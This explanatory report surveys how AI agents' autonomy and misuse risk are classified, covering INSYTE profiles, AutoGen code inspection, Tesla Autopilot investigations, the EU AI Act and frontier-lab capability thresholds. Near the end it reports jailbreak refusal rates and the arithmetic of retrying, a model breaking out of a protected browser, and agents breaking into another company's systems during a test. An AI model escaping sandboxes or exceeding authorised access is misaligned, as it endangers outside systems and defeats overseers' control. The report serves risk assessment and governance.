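Feng and colleagues also discuss measuring how much involvement an agent requests, which can differ from how much it needs. An agent may ask for advice it could do without, or continue with a mistaken plan without asking for help.

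It is sensible to record the designed level and the tested level side by side. In the invented example, an agent that needs level 3 but runs at level 5 fails 38 tasks in 100 instead of 15. A provider who saw those figures could add a consultation step or sell the agent for easier work. If the tested level is higher than the designed one, users are supervising the agent more than the pass mark requires, which may be what a hospital or a bank wants.

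Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, make autonomy a matter of capability from the start. They break a task into steps, count the steps to measure its complexity, and define autonomy as the greatest complexity at which the agent's success rate reaches a chosen threshold:

autonomy = max {*k* : SR(*k*) ≥ *H*}

Here *k* is the number of steps, SR(*k*) is the success rate on tasks with that many steps, and *H* is the threshold. If an agent succeeds on 95% of one-step tasks, 88% of two-step tasks, 81% of three-step tasks and 70% of longer tasks (invented figures), its autonomy at a threshold of 80% is 3. A user who wants a longer job done to that standard can split it into pieces of three steps or fewer.

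This 3 is unrelated to the 3 on the scale of user roles and would stay the same if the provider added an approval before every step, as long as the approver never changed anything. The formula also takes the highest *k* that passes, even if the agent fails at a lower one. That can happen in practice, since Wang and colleagues found that agents had particular trouble with some of the simpler tasks that involve finding information or coordinating with others.

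### Reading autonomy from code

Running an agent to measure its autonomy costs money, and the agent may do damage during the test. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) instead tried reading the code that connects a language model to tools, other agents and people. They rated five attributes of this code as showing lower, middle or higher autonomy.

The pilot covered ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework. Five were the most popular on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the other five were notable for other reasons. Three researchers rated each application and then agreed on a joint score.

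| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Applications rated higher | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | The agent can only converse. | It can run any code. | 8 of 10 | 0.30 |
| Environment | The developer limits its internet access, memory and computing power. | It can reach the internet and the machine it runs on. | 7 of 10 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed order. | Their exchanges have no set end. | 3 of 10 | 0.67 |
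| Human in the loop | It always consults a person. | It never does. | 7 of 10 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Users get dashboards or explanations. | Nobody keeps logs. | None | 0.47 |

Some of these ratings come from a single line of code. In AutoGen, a setting for human input can be "always", "terminate" or "never". With "always", the agent asks for human input after every step. With "never", it doesn't wait for human input once it has started.

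The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, a measure of how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Across all five attributes, kappa was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial agreement.

The low figure of 0.30 for actions may exaggerate how much the raters disagreed. Eight of the ten applications ended up in one category, and raters who mostly choose the same category will often agree by chance. If the joint scores are a fair guide to how often the raters chose each category, chance agreement was about 68% for actions (0.8² + 0.2²) and 38% for orchestration. On that estimate, the raters agreed almost as often on actions (about 78% of the time) as on orchestration (80%).

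Actions were still difficult to score, because developers can add their own tools or a second framework, and a rater who looks only at the AutoGen settings will miss them.

Code is good evidence of what a developer has enabled. By default, AutoGen runs code inside a container, a sealed-off part of the machine, but the developers of one application, Composio, consistently overrode that default. An assessor could discover this in minutes by reading the code, without running it.

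Inspection is weaker evidence of how the agent will behave with a user. Cihon and colleagues list several things it can miss, including behaviour that emerges only in complex surroundings, adjustments the agent makes in response to what a user says, and dependence on outside data. The setting for human input can also mislead. An application may have one agent that always consults the user and several others behind it that never do, so most of the work happens without human involvement.

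The code also may not show what the application is for. AutoGen Studio lets users build their own agents, with or without human approval, so a rating of the Studio covers what users could build, not what they have built. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check for similar reasons. It is safe and takes few resources, but it can't capture how user and agent interact.

### One coding agent in four settings

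These methods give different results for a coding agent, which uses a language model to write and change software. Suppose a company buys one to fix bugs. The agent reads the company's code, edits files, runs tests and submits the result. The company considers four ways of using it.

- **Approval of each action:** A developer approves every edit and every command. The agent works on an isolated copy of the code.
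- **Automatic approval:** The agent goes ahead without asking, still on the isolated copy. The developer does other work and looks in when the agent reports a problem.
- **Unattended:** The agent works through a queue of bugs overnight on the isolated copy. Once a week the team checks a sample of what it did.
- **Unattended on live systems:** Supervision is the same, but the agent now works on the code that customers are using, alongside other developers and automated tools, and with access to the internet.

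The illustrative INSYTE scores below come from applying the level descriptions to this invented agent. Another assessor might differ by a level on some of them.

| Dimension | Approval of each action | Automatic approval | Unattended | Unattended on live systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Adaptiveness | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Breadth of functionality | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
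| Depth of functionality | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Environmental diversity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Environmental dynamism | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Independence from intervention | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Independence from oversight | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Only the last two rows change across the first three settings, because the company changes only the supervision. In the first setting, intervention could arguably score 0, since the agent does nothing until somebody clicks. It scores 1 here because Porter and colleagues suggest taking the higher level when in doubt.

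The move to live systems changes only the two environmental rows. The agent causes almost everything that happens in the isolated copy, but in the live code a colleague may rewrite a file while the agent is editing it.

The top four rows stay the same only while the company uses the agent for the same work. If the company restricted the agent to correcting spelling in comments, breadth and depth would fall to about 1, although the software could still do everything it did before. If the company also used the agent for invoices and advertising copy, breadth would rise to 5. Underspecification would stay at 4 in every case, because it depends on how the engineers built the system and not on what a customer does with it.

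On the scale of user roles, the first setting is level 1 if the developer also plans the work. Automatic approval is level 4, since the agent turns to the developer only when it gets stuck. The two unattended settings are level 5 if the developer can influence the agent only by shutting it down. Real products seldom fit one level neatly, because a developer can usually stop a coding agent and edit its files by hand, which Feng and colleagues list as a feature of level 2.

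A code inspection would distinguish the first setting from the second if the approval rule were in the agent's code, but not if each developer set the rule as a preference on their own machine. An assisted evaluation might give all four settings the same level, because it measures the help the agent needs to pass, and the agent is the same in all four. The last setting might get a lower level if the live code is harder to work on.

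### What a number hides and what a profile hides

The scale of user roles puts both unattended settings at the same level, so the company could move the agent from an isolated copy to its customers' software without changing the score. This is the main weakness of a single autonomy score, which measures one thing, usually the user's involvement, and doesn't reflect changes in anything else.

Adding up a profile's scores can hide differences in risk. Porter and colleagues suggest that regulators and insurers could calculate an overall risk score from INSYTE shapes. The simplest way would be to add up the eight scores, which gives 21, 25, 28 and 32 for the four settings. Dropping approval of each action adds 4 points, and so does moving the unattended agent to live systems. An assessor who saw only the totals would treat these changes as equal, even though the first removes a check on work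 that can't leave the isolated copy and the second lets the agent break a product that people are using.

Safin and Balta score autonomy and agency separately. Their agency scale runs from models that can only work on the text they receive, through agents that can make changes that are easy to undo, to agents that can make changes that are hard to undo. The coding agent is at level 2 for agency on the isolated copy, but at level 5 on live systems if it can release its changes to customers. The agency score therefore reflects the move to live systems, which the user's role doesn't reflect. They also point out that whether an action can be undone depends on the action itself. For example, a developer's approval doesn't make deleting the customer database reversible.

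They argue that the two numbers should limit each other, so that the more independently an agent works, the less power to do harm its provider gives it. An agent that only reads new legislation and posts summaries can run unsupervised, but one that files contracts probably should not.

In 2025, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel proposed profiling AI agents on four dimensions. Autonomy is the agent's independence from control and oversight. Efficacy covers how significantly it affects the world and whether its surroundings are simulated, digital or physical. Goal complexity is how intricate its objectives are, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) sets out the levels for three of these dimensions. For generality, for example, a level 1 agent has mastered a single task, such as one game, and a level 5 agent can do every cognitive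 task that people can.

Porter and colleagues criticise this profile for combining freedom from intervention and freedom from oversight in one dimension. If a team stops approving the coding agent's actions but still watches every one of them, the agent has more freedom from intervention but no more freedom from oversight, and it is unclear how much the combined score should change. They also criticise the profile for leaving out adaptiveness and differences between physical environments.

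Efficacy, however, covers how bad a mistake would be, which none of INSYTE's eight dimensions measures. A coding agent that fixes bugs in a puzzle game and one that fixes bugs in software for calculating drug doses could have the same INSYTE shape if their teams supervise them in the same way. The second agent should score higher for efficacy on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile. An assessor who uses INSYTE has to get severity from another source, such as the risk class.

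Level numbers also can't be compared across schemes. Level 3 on the scale of user roles means the agent consults its user. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale of autonomy, which they adapted from the levels for self-driving cars, it means the agent performs most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions. On INSYTE's scale for intervention, it means people need to step in only rarely, and only when the system runs for a long time.

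All of these schemes can describe the coding agent in any of the four settings, but before release the provider chooses which one to score, and it picks the one it intends. Porter and colleagues note that some scores may change between intended and unintended use, though none of their worked examples covers unintended use. If the provider charts the coding agent on the assumption that a developer approves each action, the agent scores 1 for independence from intervention and 0 for independence from oversight. A developer who turns on automatic approval raises those scores to 3 and 2, and the provider may never find out.

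## Assessing foreseeable misuse by ordinary users

A developer who turns on automatic approval, against the coding agent's instructions, means no harm. Clicking through every edit is tedious, and the agent has been right all morning. The provider could have predicted this, so it is reasonably foreseeable misuse. An assessor can deal with it before release in three steps:

1. List the ways in which ordinary users may depart from the intended purpose.
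2. Estimate how likely each departure is and how much harm it could do.
3. Decide whether to design the departure out, warn users against it, or accept it as a use of the product, with whatever risk class that use brings.

People who mean harm need a separate assessment.

### From a list of departures to a decision

Suppose a company sells a language-learning app that marks spoken and written exercises. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system that grades university students' progress is high-risk, but a language app for informal learning that leads to no qualification is not.

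The assessor can list foreseeable misuses by considering how people might depart from the statement of intended purpose, which for this app describes adults practising a language at home. A traveller may use the app to translate a medicine label, or a teacher may copy its marks into school reports. The assessor can find other examples in complaints about similar products and in the company's own advertising.

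The figures below are invented, for an app with 200,000 learners a year.

| Departure | Learners involved | Chance of harm | People harmed | The harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learners copy answers from another tool. | 40,000 | 50% | 20,000 | They learn less. |
| Teachers copy the app's marks into school reports. | 4,000 | 5% | 200 | A pupil gets the wrong grade. |
| Travellers translate medicine labels. | 2,000 | 0.5% | 10 | Someone takes the wrong dose. |

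Ranking these departures from intended use by the number of people harmed would put copied answers first, although they are the only departure the company can safely ignore. It is better to assess likelihood and severity separately until the final decision.

The company can stop people from using the app on medicine labels by making it refuse any text that is not part of an exercise. For school reports, it can stop teachers from exporting marks for named pupils, or it can print a warning, which is cheaper but weaker. It can also start selling to schools, in which case grading pupils becomes part of the intended purpose and the app becomes high-risk. It can't safely forbid school use in its terms while its advertisements show a grateful teacher, because under the draft guidelines the app's whole presentation counts.

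Likelihood is the hardest figure to get before release. A trial with fifty teachers would give a rough idea of how many copy the marks. But it would be poor at predicting misuse that grows with familiarity, because a teacher who checks every mark in the first hour may have stopped checking by the third month.

### What Article 9 requires

The EU AI Act makes part of this procedure compulsory for high-risk systems. Under *Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition, the provider must identify and evaluate risks throughout the system's life, and the evaluation must cover reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The provider must judge the residual risk acceptable, and must look for measures in this order:

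1. Eliminate or reduce the risk through design and development, as far as is technically feasible.
2. Where appropriate, add measures to mitigate and control what is left.
3. Give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

A warning in the manual can't replace a design change that the provider could feasibly have made. When choosing measures, the provider must also consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer.

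The wording is unclear on whether the provider has to act on misuse or only evaluate it. One paragraph requires measures against the risks found in intended use and doesn't mention misuse. A later one requires the provider to reduce all the risks it has identified and evaluated, which include those from misuse. Teichmann, in *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, takes the broader view that providers must anticipate foreseeable misuse and apply measures that reflect the state of the art. That is the safer reading for a provider, since evaluating misuse without acting on it would not protect anyone.

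Article 9, however, covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. Its testing rules also refer to the intended purpose, so a provider could arguably pass every required test without ever testing for misuse. An assessor should ask for misuse tests separately.

None of this changes the risk class, which depends on the intended purpose. Suppose the language company sells a school version for grading pupils, which is high-risk, and tells schools not to use it for pupils who stammer, because it marks pauses as mistakes. Some teachers will forget, so the company must evaluate that misuse and should probably add a setting that ignores pauses. The app is high-risk with or without the setting. If a teacher used the home version for grading, it would mark a stammering pupil just as badly, but Article 9 does not apply to that version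 because it is not high-risk.

How a developer handles misuse can also change a score directly. For psychological harm, the Special Competitive Studies Project tells assessors to give the top score of 5 if the developer has not systematically and successfully dealt with unwanted uses, and the bottom score of 1 if it has. Under the AI Act, safeguards against misuse help the provider comply but do not change the system's risk class.

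### Level 2 with nobody watching

Driver assistance has the longest record of foreseeable misuse. SAE J3016, the car industry's standard for describing driving automation, has levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. The manufacturer's design intent determines the level, so the car is still Level 2 if the driver starts reading messages and nobody is watching the road.

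Porter and colleagues note that the car industry uses terms such as "Level 2+" and "Level 2++" to get round regulatory uncertainty about Level 3. Drivers could easily take the plus sign to mean that the car needs less supervision.

Tesla describes its Autopilot as a Level 2 system. In May 2016, a Model S on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. According to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the driver did not brake, steer or do anything else to avoid the collision.

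In *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), NHTSA later reviewed 956 crashes, up to August 2023, in which Autopilot was initially alleged to be in use. That total overstates the problem, because in 377 cases the investigators found that another vehicle was at fault or that Autopilot was not fully engaged or had nothing to do with the crash, or they couldn't tell.

The clearest evidence of inattention comes from 211 crashes in which the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. Thirteen of these crashes killed a total of 14 people. In 109 of the 211, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 150 metres in five seconds. In crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked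 less than a second before impact or not at all.

These drivers had satisfied Tesla's own checks on their attention. The checks measured something that a distracted person could still do.

In another 111 crashes, the driver appeared to have switched off the automatic steering without noticing, while the cruise control kept the car moving. A list of departures from intended use that covered only laziness would leave out this kind of mistake.

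NHTSA attributed part of the problem to Autopilot's design. When drivers tried to adjust the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched off its steering. The other makers' systems that the agency tested paused and then resumed. The agency thought Autopilot's response could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. It also objected to the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver is not in control.

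The counts do not show how dangerous Autopilot was per kilometre, or whether it was worse than ordinary driving. Tesla mostly received data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. The investigation does establish that in many of these crashes, a hazard was in plain view and neither the car nor the driver reacted in time.

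In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger controls to Autopilot through a software update. Autopilot remained a Level 2 system after the recall. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, concluding that a gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

On the same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update worked. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars. It also reports that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) reports that 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8%, had the update. That figure measures installation, and drivers of updated cars can still be inattentive. The agency does not appear to have announced a result from the inquiry by early December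 2026.

### The newer Tesla investigations

Attention has since moved to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a more capable Tesla system that still needs a driver to watch it. The Chinese news agency Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) reports on an investigation into FSD's traffic violations. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* covers a separate inquiry into FSD in poor visibility. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) describes a third, into a feature for moving a car by phone.

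| Subject | Cars | Reports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FSD running red lights and breaking other traffic rules | 2.88 million | 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 people injured | Preliminary evaluation opened in October 2025 |
| FSD failing to warn drivers when its cameras can't see properly | 3.2 million | 9 incidents, one of them fatal | Engineering analysis opened in March 2026 |
| Drivers moving cars remotely with Actually Smart Summon | 2.6 million | About 100 crashes, no injuries | Closed in April 2026 |

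The remote-driving feature had far more reported crashes than the visibility problem, but they happened at low speed and mostly caused minor damage. NHTSA closed the remote-driving case and escalated the visibility case. An assessor should likewise weigh the severity of a harm along with its likelihood.

The visibility inquiry also makes it harder to say what counts as misuse. NHTSA (2026) is examining whether FSD can detect that its view has deteriorated and alert the driver in time to respond. Sriram and Shepardson report for Reuters that the agency is concerned that the system missed common conditions such as glare and dust, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Looking away for ten minutes is misuse, but a driver who glances down for two seconds and gets the warning too late may be using the car normally and relying on a poor warning system.

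The agency must conduct an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall. In July 2026 it sent Tesla more questions, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report that cites the news site Electrek. The agency asked whether 15 marketing statements by Tesla and Elon Musk implied more automation than the system has. It also asked about a 2024 change that turned the visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. If the advertising did exaggerate, some drivers who look away are doing roughly what the company led them to expect they could do, and it is hard to blame the misuse on them alone.

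*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, November 2026) describes three more deadly crashes in the United States in which Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (FSD) was reportedly on. A system that is on during a crash did not necessarily cause it. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a Model 3 that hit a family's house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

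### Chatbots that answer like medical devices

The foreseeable misuse of a general-purpose chatbot is asking it questions that its provider has told people not to ask. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that chatbots carry statements against clinical use, yet the public increasingly relies on them for health decisions. Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* reports that clinicians are also increasingly adopting chatbots for clinical decisions.

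Some software that advises health professionals is exempt from US medical device regulation. To qualify, the software must, among other things, support a professional's judgement without replacing it and let the professional review the basis for its recommendations. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether instructions could keep a chatbot within this exemption.

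The researchers used 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. The opening prompt told the model that it was a decision support tool without FDA authorisation, used in a doctor's office. It instructed the model to support the professional and not to give specific directives, especially in urgent cases. The researchers then asked for advice on preventive care, and then on an emergency such as a cardiac arrest or a stroke. Finally, they posed as an intern who didn't know what to do and pleaded with the model.

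They did this five times in each of five specialties, so each model gave 25 responses to each request. They then repeated everything with a longer prompt that included 48 examples from FDA guidance. The table gives the share of final responses that resembled a regulated device, for example by naming a specific diagnosis or treatment in an emergency.

| Request | GPT-4 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive care, either prompt | 0% | 0% |
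| Emergency, short prompt | 100% | 52% |
| Emergency, prompt with 48 examples | 100% | 52% |
| Intern's plea, short prompt | 80% | 36% |
| Intern's plea, prompt with 48 examples | 68% | 76% |

The longer prompt did not change the overall rate in emergencies. After the intern's plea, Llama-3 did worse with the examples than without them. GPT-4 improved from 20 responses out of 25 to 17, but that could easily be chance. Both models are old, and current ones may follow such instructions better, so the percentages are a poor guide to how today's chatbots behave. They are still a good reason to test an instruction before counting it as a safeguard.

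All the advice was clinically appropriate, although some of it, such as giving intravenous antibiotics, suited only a trained clinician. That affects the estimate of harm, which is the product of three things:

expected harm = (how often clinicians ask) × (how often the chatbot answers like a device) × (how much harm the answer does)

Weissman and colleagues measured the middle term. Their results also suggest that the last term was small in these scenarios, at least for trained users. An assessor still needs a number for the first term, because "a growing rate" cannot be multiplied.

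The test for a device has changed since the study. Under FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls this a significant departure from the 2022 version. Software for urgent decisions still falls outside the exemption, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. Software that makes recommendations to patients or carers also meets the definition of a device, though the agency does not enforce the rules against every such product.

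The emergency answers in the study would therefore still be device-like in 2026. That does not make GPT-4 a device, because the criteria concern what the maker intends the software to do. A doctor can get the same answer from a regulated device or an unregulated chatbot, depending on how the company sold the software.

*From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, a 2026 paper on misdiagnosis, argues that language models can't meet the test of independent review. A model's explanation of its advice is another output and may not reflect how the model reached that advice, and a genuine citation may not support the claim attached to it. This is a sound warning to clinicians, but it sets a stricter standard than the FDA does. In its guidance, the FDA asks for a plain-language account of the method, the data and the validation, along with the relevant facts about the patient, but not for a view of the model's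 internal computation.

### Approval without attention

The provider of a coding agent may state that a developer approves every action, but a developer who clicks "approve" without reading isn't supervising the agent. On INSYTE, independence from intervention stays at 1 because the agent still stops and waits for approval. Independence from oversight can rise from 0 to 5 if nobody looks at the work until something breaks.

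An invented example gives an idea of the size of the effect. The agent proposes 1,000 actions in a week, and 20 of them are harmful. The number that get through is:

harmful actions × (1 − share read × share of harmful actions caught when read)

Of 20 harmful actions, a developer who reads every action and catches 90% of the harmful ones lets 2 through. An equally skilled developer who reads only a tenth of the actions lets about 18 through, nearly as many as if there were no approval step. The provider's documents describe the developer who reads everything.

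Testers can't tell the careful developer from the careless one by approval rate. The careful developer approves 982 actions out of 1,000 and the careless one about 998, and either rate could come from a satisfied user of a good agent. Testers can learn more by planting mistakes. Suppose they mix 50 obviously wrong but harmless proposals in with the real ones, and the developer rejects 5. The estimated catch rate is then 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 21%. Testers should run this test after some weeks of normal use, when the novelty has worn off.

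The Autopilot crashes are relevant because those drivers also passed a formal check while paying too little attention. The comparison is imperfect. An office worker approving an agent's file edits has more time than a driver, who must react within seconds, because the agent waits for approval. But the worker also has much less to lose, and drivers looked away even when their own lives were at stake.

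How far people over-rely on automated advice in other settings is disputed. Cooley points out that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single article from 2004, published by an aeronautics institute before smartphones were widespread. The concern may still be valid, but the article is too old to provide a rate of over-reliance for a hospital ward in 2026, so an assessor should measure that rate with the actual users.

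Careless approval seldom changes a system's risk class under the AI Act, but Arthur Cox describes human oversight as a compliance requirement for high-risk systems. Careless approval also weakens any claim to an Article 6(3) exemption that relies on human review.

Article 9's order of remedies is useful for approval steps even where the article does not apply. The provider can have the agent ask only about consequential actions, so that requests are rare enough to get some attention. It can also make the developer type a database's name before the agent deletes that database. Telling people in the manual to read carefully comes last. Tesla's recall is a reason to be wary of safeguards that users can switch off, because the people who most need an attention check are likely to be the first to disable it.

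### Should predictable misuse count towards the class?

A driving level describes who is supposed to do what, and the driver of a Level 2 car needs to know that watching the road is still their job. If a car moved up the scale whenever its driver stopped watching, the worst-supervised cars would carry the labels that indicate the most automation. For driving levels, this is a better argument for design-based classification than its supporters' claim that a maker should not answer for its customers' conduct.

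The opposing view is that predictable misuse is part of how a product works. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that the FDA should regulate ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot for health questions, as a medical device. They say its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms because it has no real safeguards against large-scale use for that purpose. This interprets "intended" too broadly, since a company can expect a use without wanting it. The argument is stronger where the company's choices encourage the misuse, as NHTSA thought the name "Autopilot" did.

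The dispute matters less when the law gives regulators another way to address misuse, because the class can then safely describe the design alone. NHTSA's power to act on safety defects does not depend on a system's automation level, so it had no need to change Autopilot's level. It could treat weak controls on misuse as a defect and get a recall.

More depends on classification under the AI Act and the FDA's rules. Article 9 of the Act requires a provider to consider misuse only if the system is already classified as high-risk, and the FDA's device rules apply only to devices. A provider whose product falls outside these classes has no duty under either set of rules to address misuse, however common it becomes. This makes the argument for counting predictable misuse in the classification much stronger.

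The EU's ban on software for making sexual images shows how a law could take misuse into account without holding the provider responsible for everything its customers do. The foreseeable creation of such images brings a system under the ban only if its provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A similar rule for the high-risk class would cover an office assistant that ranks job applicants on request, unless its provider had made a serious attempt to prevent that use. The provider would be less certain of its system's classification, because it would have to judge before release whether a regulator would find its safeguards adequate. But it would also have a reason to build safeguards, which it lacks when a well-drafted exclusion is enough to keep the system out of the class.

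## Assessing deliberate misuse and setting capability thresholds

A ban in the terms of service does not stop someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers. They can lie about why they are asking and try again if the first request fails. Some schemes therefore ignore the provider's stated purpose and classify a model by what it could help someone do.

Three of these schemes come from companies that develop the most advanced models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers the Claude models, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the models behind ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers Google's. The EU AI Act's legal class of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk has a similar aim.

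The companies' thresholds cover only very large harms. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that writes convincing scam emails could cause a lot of harm without crossing any of these thresholds.

### How much does the model add?

Some attackers would succeed without AI, so the assessor has to estimate the model's own contribution, usually called uplift:

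uplift = success rate with the model − success rate with the baseline tools

The harm that the model adds is then roughly:

added harm = number of attackers × share who get past the safeguards × uplift × harm per success

For inherent risk, the assessor assumes that every attacker gets past the safeguards. For residual risk, the assessor has to estimate how many do.

That share is easy to underestimate from a refusal rate per request, because attackers can retry. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving prohibited help with hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried twenty times would get through at least once about 83% of the time (1 − 0.915²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI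 also monitors accounts and uses classifiers (programs that detect dangerous requests), so this calculation is only illustrative.

Assessments of misuse risk also depend on the baseline chosen. OpenAI compares the help its models give novices in biology with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as the baseline for its misuse levels. Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for its higher biology threshold.

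Suppose 1,000 amateurs try to break into company networks. Ten succeed with the tools of 2021, 50 with AI models that anyone can already use, and 60 with a new model. The new model's uplift is 5 percentage points over the 2021 tools but only 1 point over the models already available.

The 2021 baseline suits a capability class because the class then stays the same when a competitor releases something dangerous. The smaller figure matters for the decision to release, since withholding the model would prevent only 10 of the 60 break-ins. Google DeepMind considers the abilities and safeguards of other public models when it makes that decision.

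But every developer can make this argument. Five releases that each add one percentage point would raise the success rate from 1% to 6%, though none would look important on its own. Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve any risk report that relies heavily on such a comparison. This requirement makes the argument harder to use casually, but it does not stop the combined increase from growing.

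To measure ability, testers should give the model at least as much help as an attacker would. OpenAI's published benchmark results for Astra come from a version with the access it gives to approved defenders, which is a better guide to the model's ability than the default product. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws. While taking it, Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In exercises led by experts, it then broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath.

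### What triggers the class, and when

| Scheme | Trigger | Do safeguards lower the class? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ability to help make chemical or biological weapons, ability to automate research, or heavy reliance on AI that could commit sabotage | No, but they count when Anthropic assesses the remaining risk. | Public release, and internal use that brings new risks from misalignment or automated research |
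| OpenAI | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | No, but they count when OpenAI decides on release. | Mainly release for High; development as well for Critical |
| Google DeepMind | Set levels of ability in weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research or evading oversight | No, but they count when Google DeepMind assesses residual risk. | Release, and high-risk internal use for AI research and misalignment |
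| EU AI Act | Abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models | Not under the Act's test of computing power. | Notification can come during training; the duties concern models on the EU market. |

In all three company schemes, the class describes inherent risk, while the decision to release depends on residual risk. For example, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet its new security controls. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company confirmed the Critical class on 1 September and released Astra broadly two days later. Astra was still classed as Critical at that point, but OpenAI released it because it judged the safeguards sufficient.

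The deployment stage matters because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model rated High needs security controls during development, and in cybersecurity it also needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. A model rated Critical needs safeguards throughout development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate ones. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to revise the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment.

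Anthropic has made its thresholds less binding. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace of development. The worry is reasonable, but outsiders can no longer assume that Anthropic will stop when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

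One of Anthropic's thresholds depends on how an AI system is used as well as what it can do. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly commit catastrophic sabotage. The same model could meet this description at an AI company that lets it help train its successors and not meet it at a business that only uses it to write supply orders.

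Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind puts much weight on misuse by its own staff at the current thresholds. Anthropic's regular risk reports must cover an internal model only if it poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, so a model's knowledge of weapons would not be enough to require its inclusion. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, and considers background checks and access restrictions enough for insiders.

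The EU class relies on a rougher measure. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the law presumes that a model has the necessary abilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. For many language models, a common estimate is:

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that a model learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is above the threshold. Training a model half that size on the same text takes about 6 × 10²⁴, which is below it.

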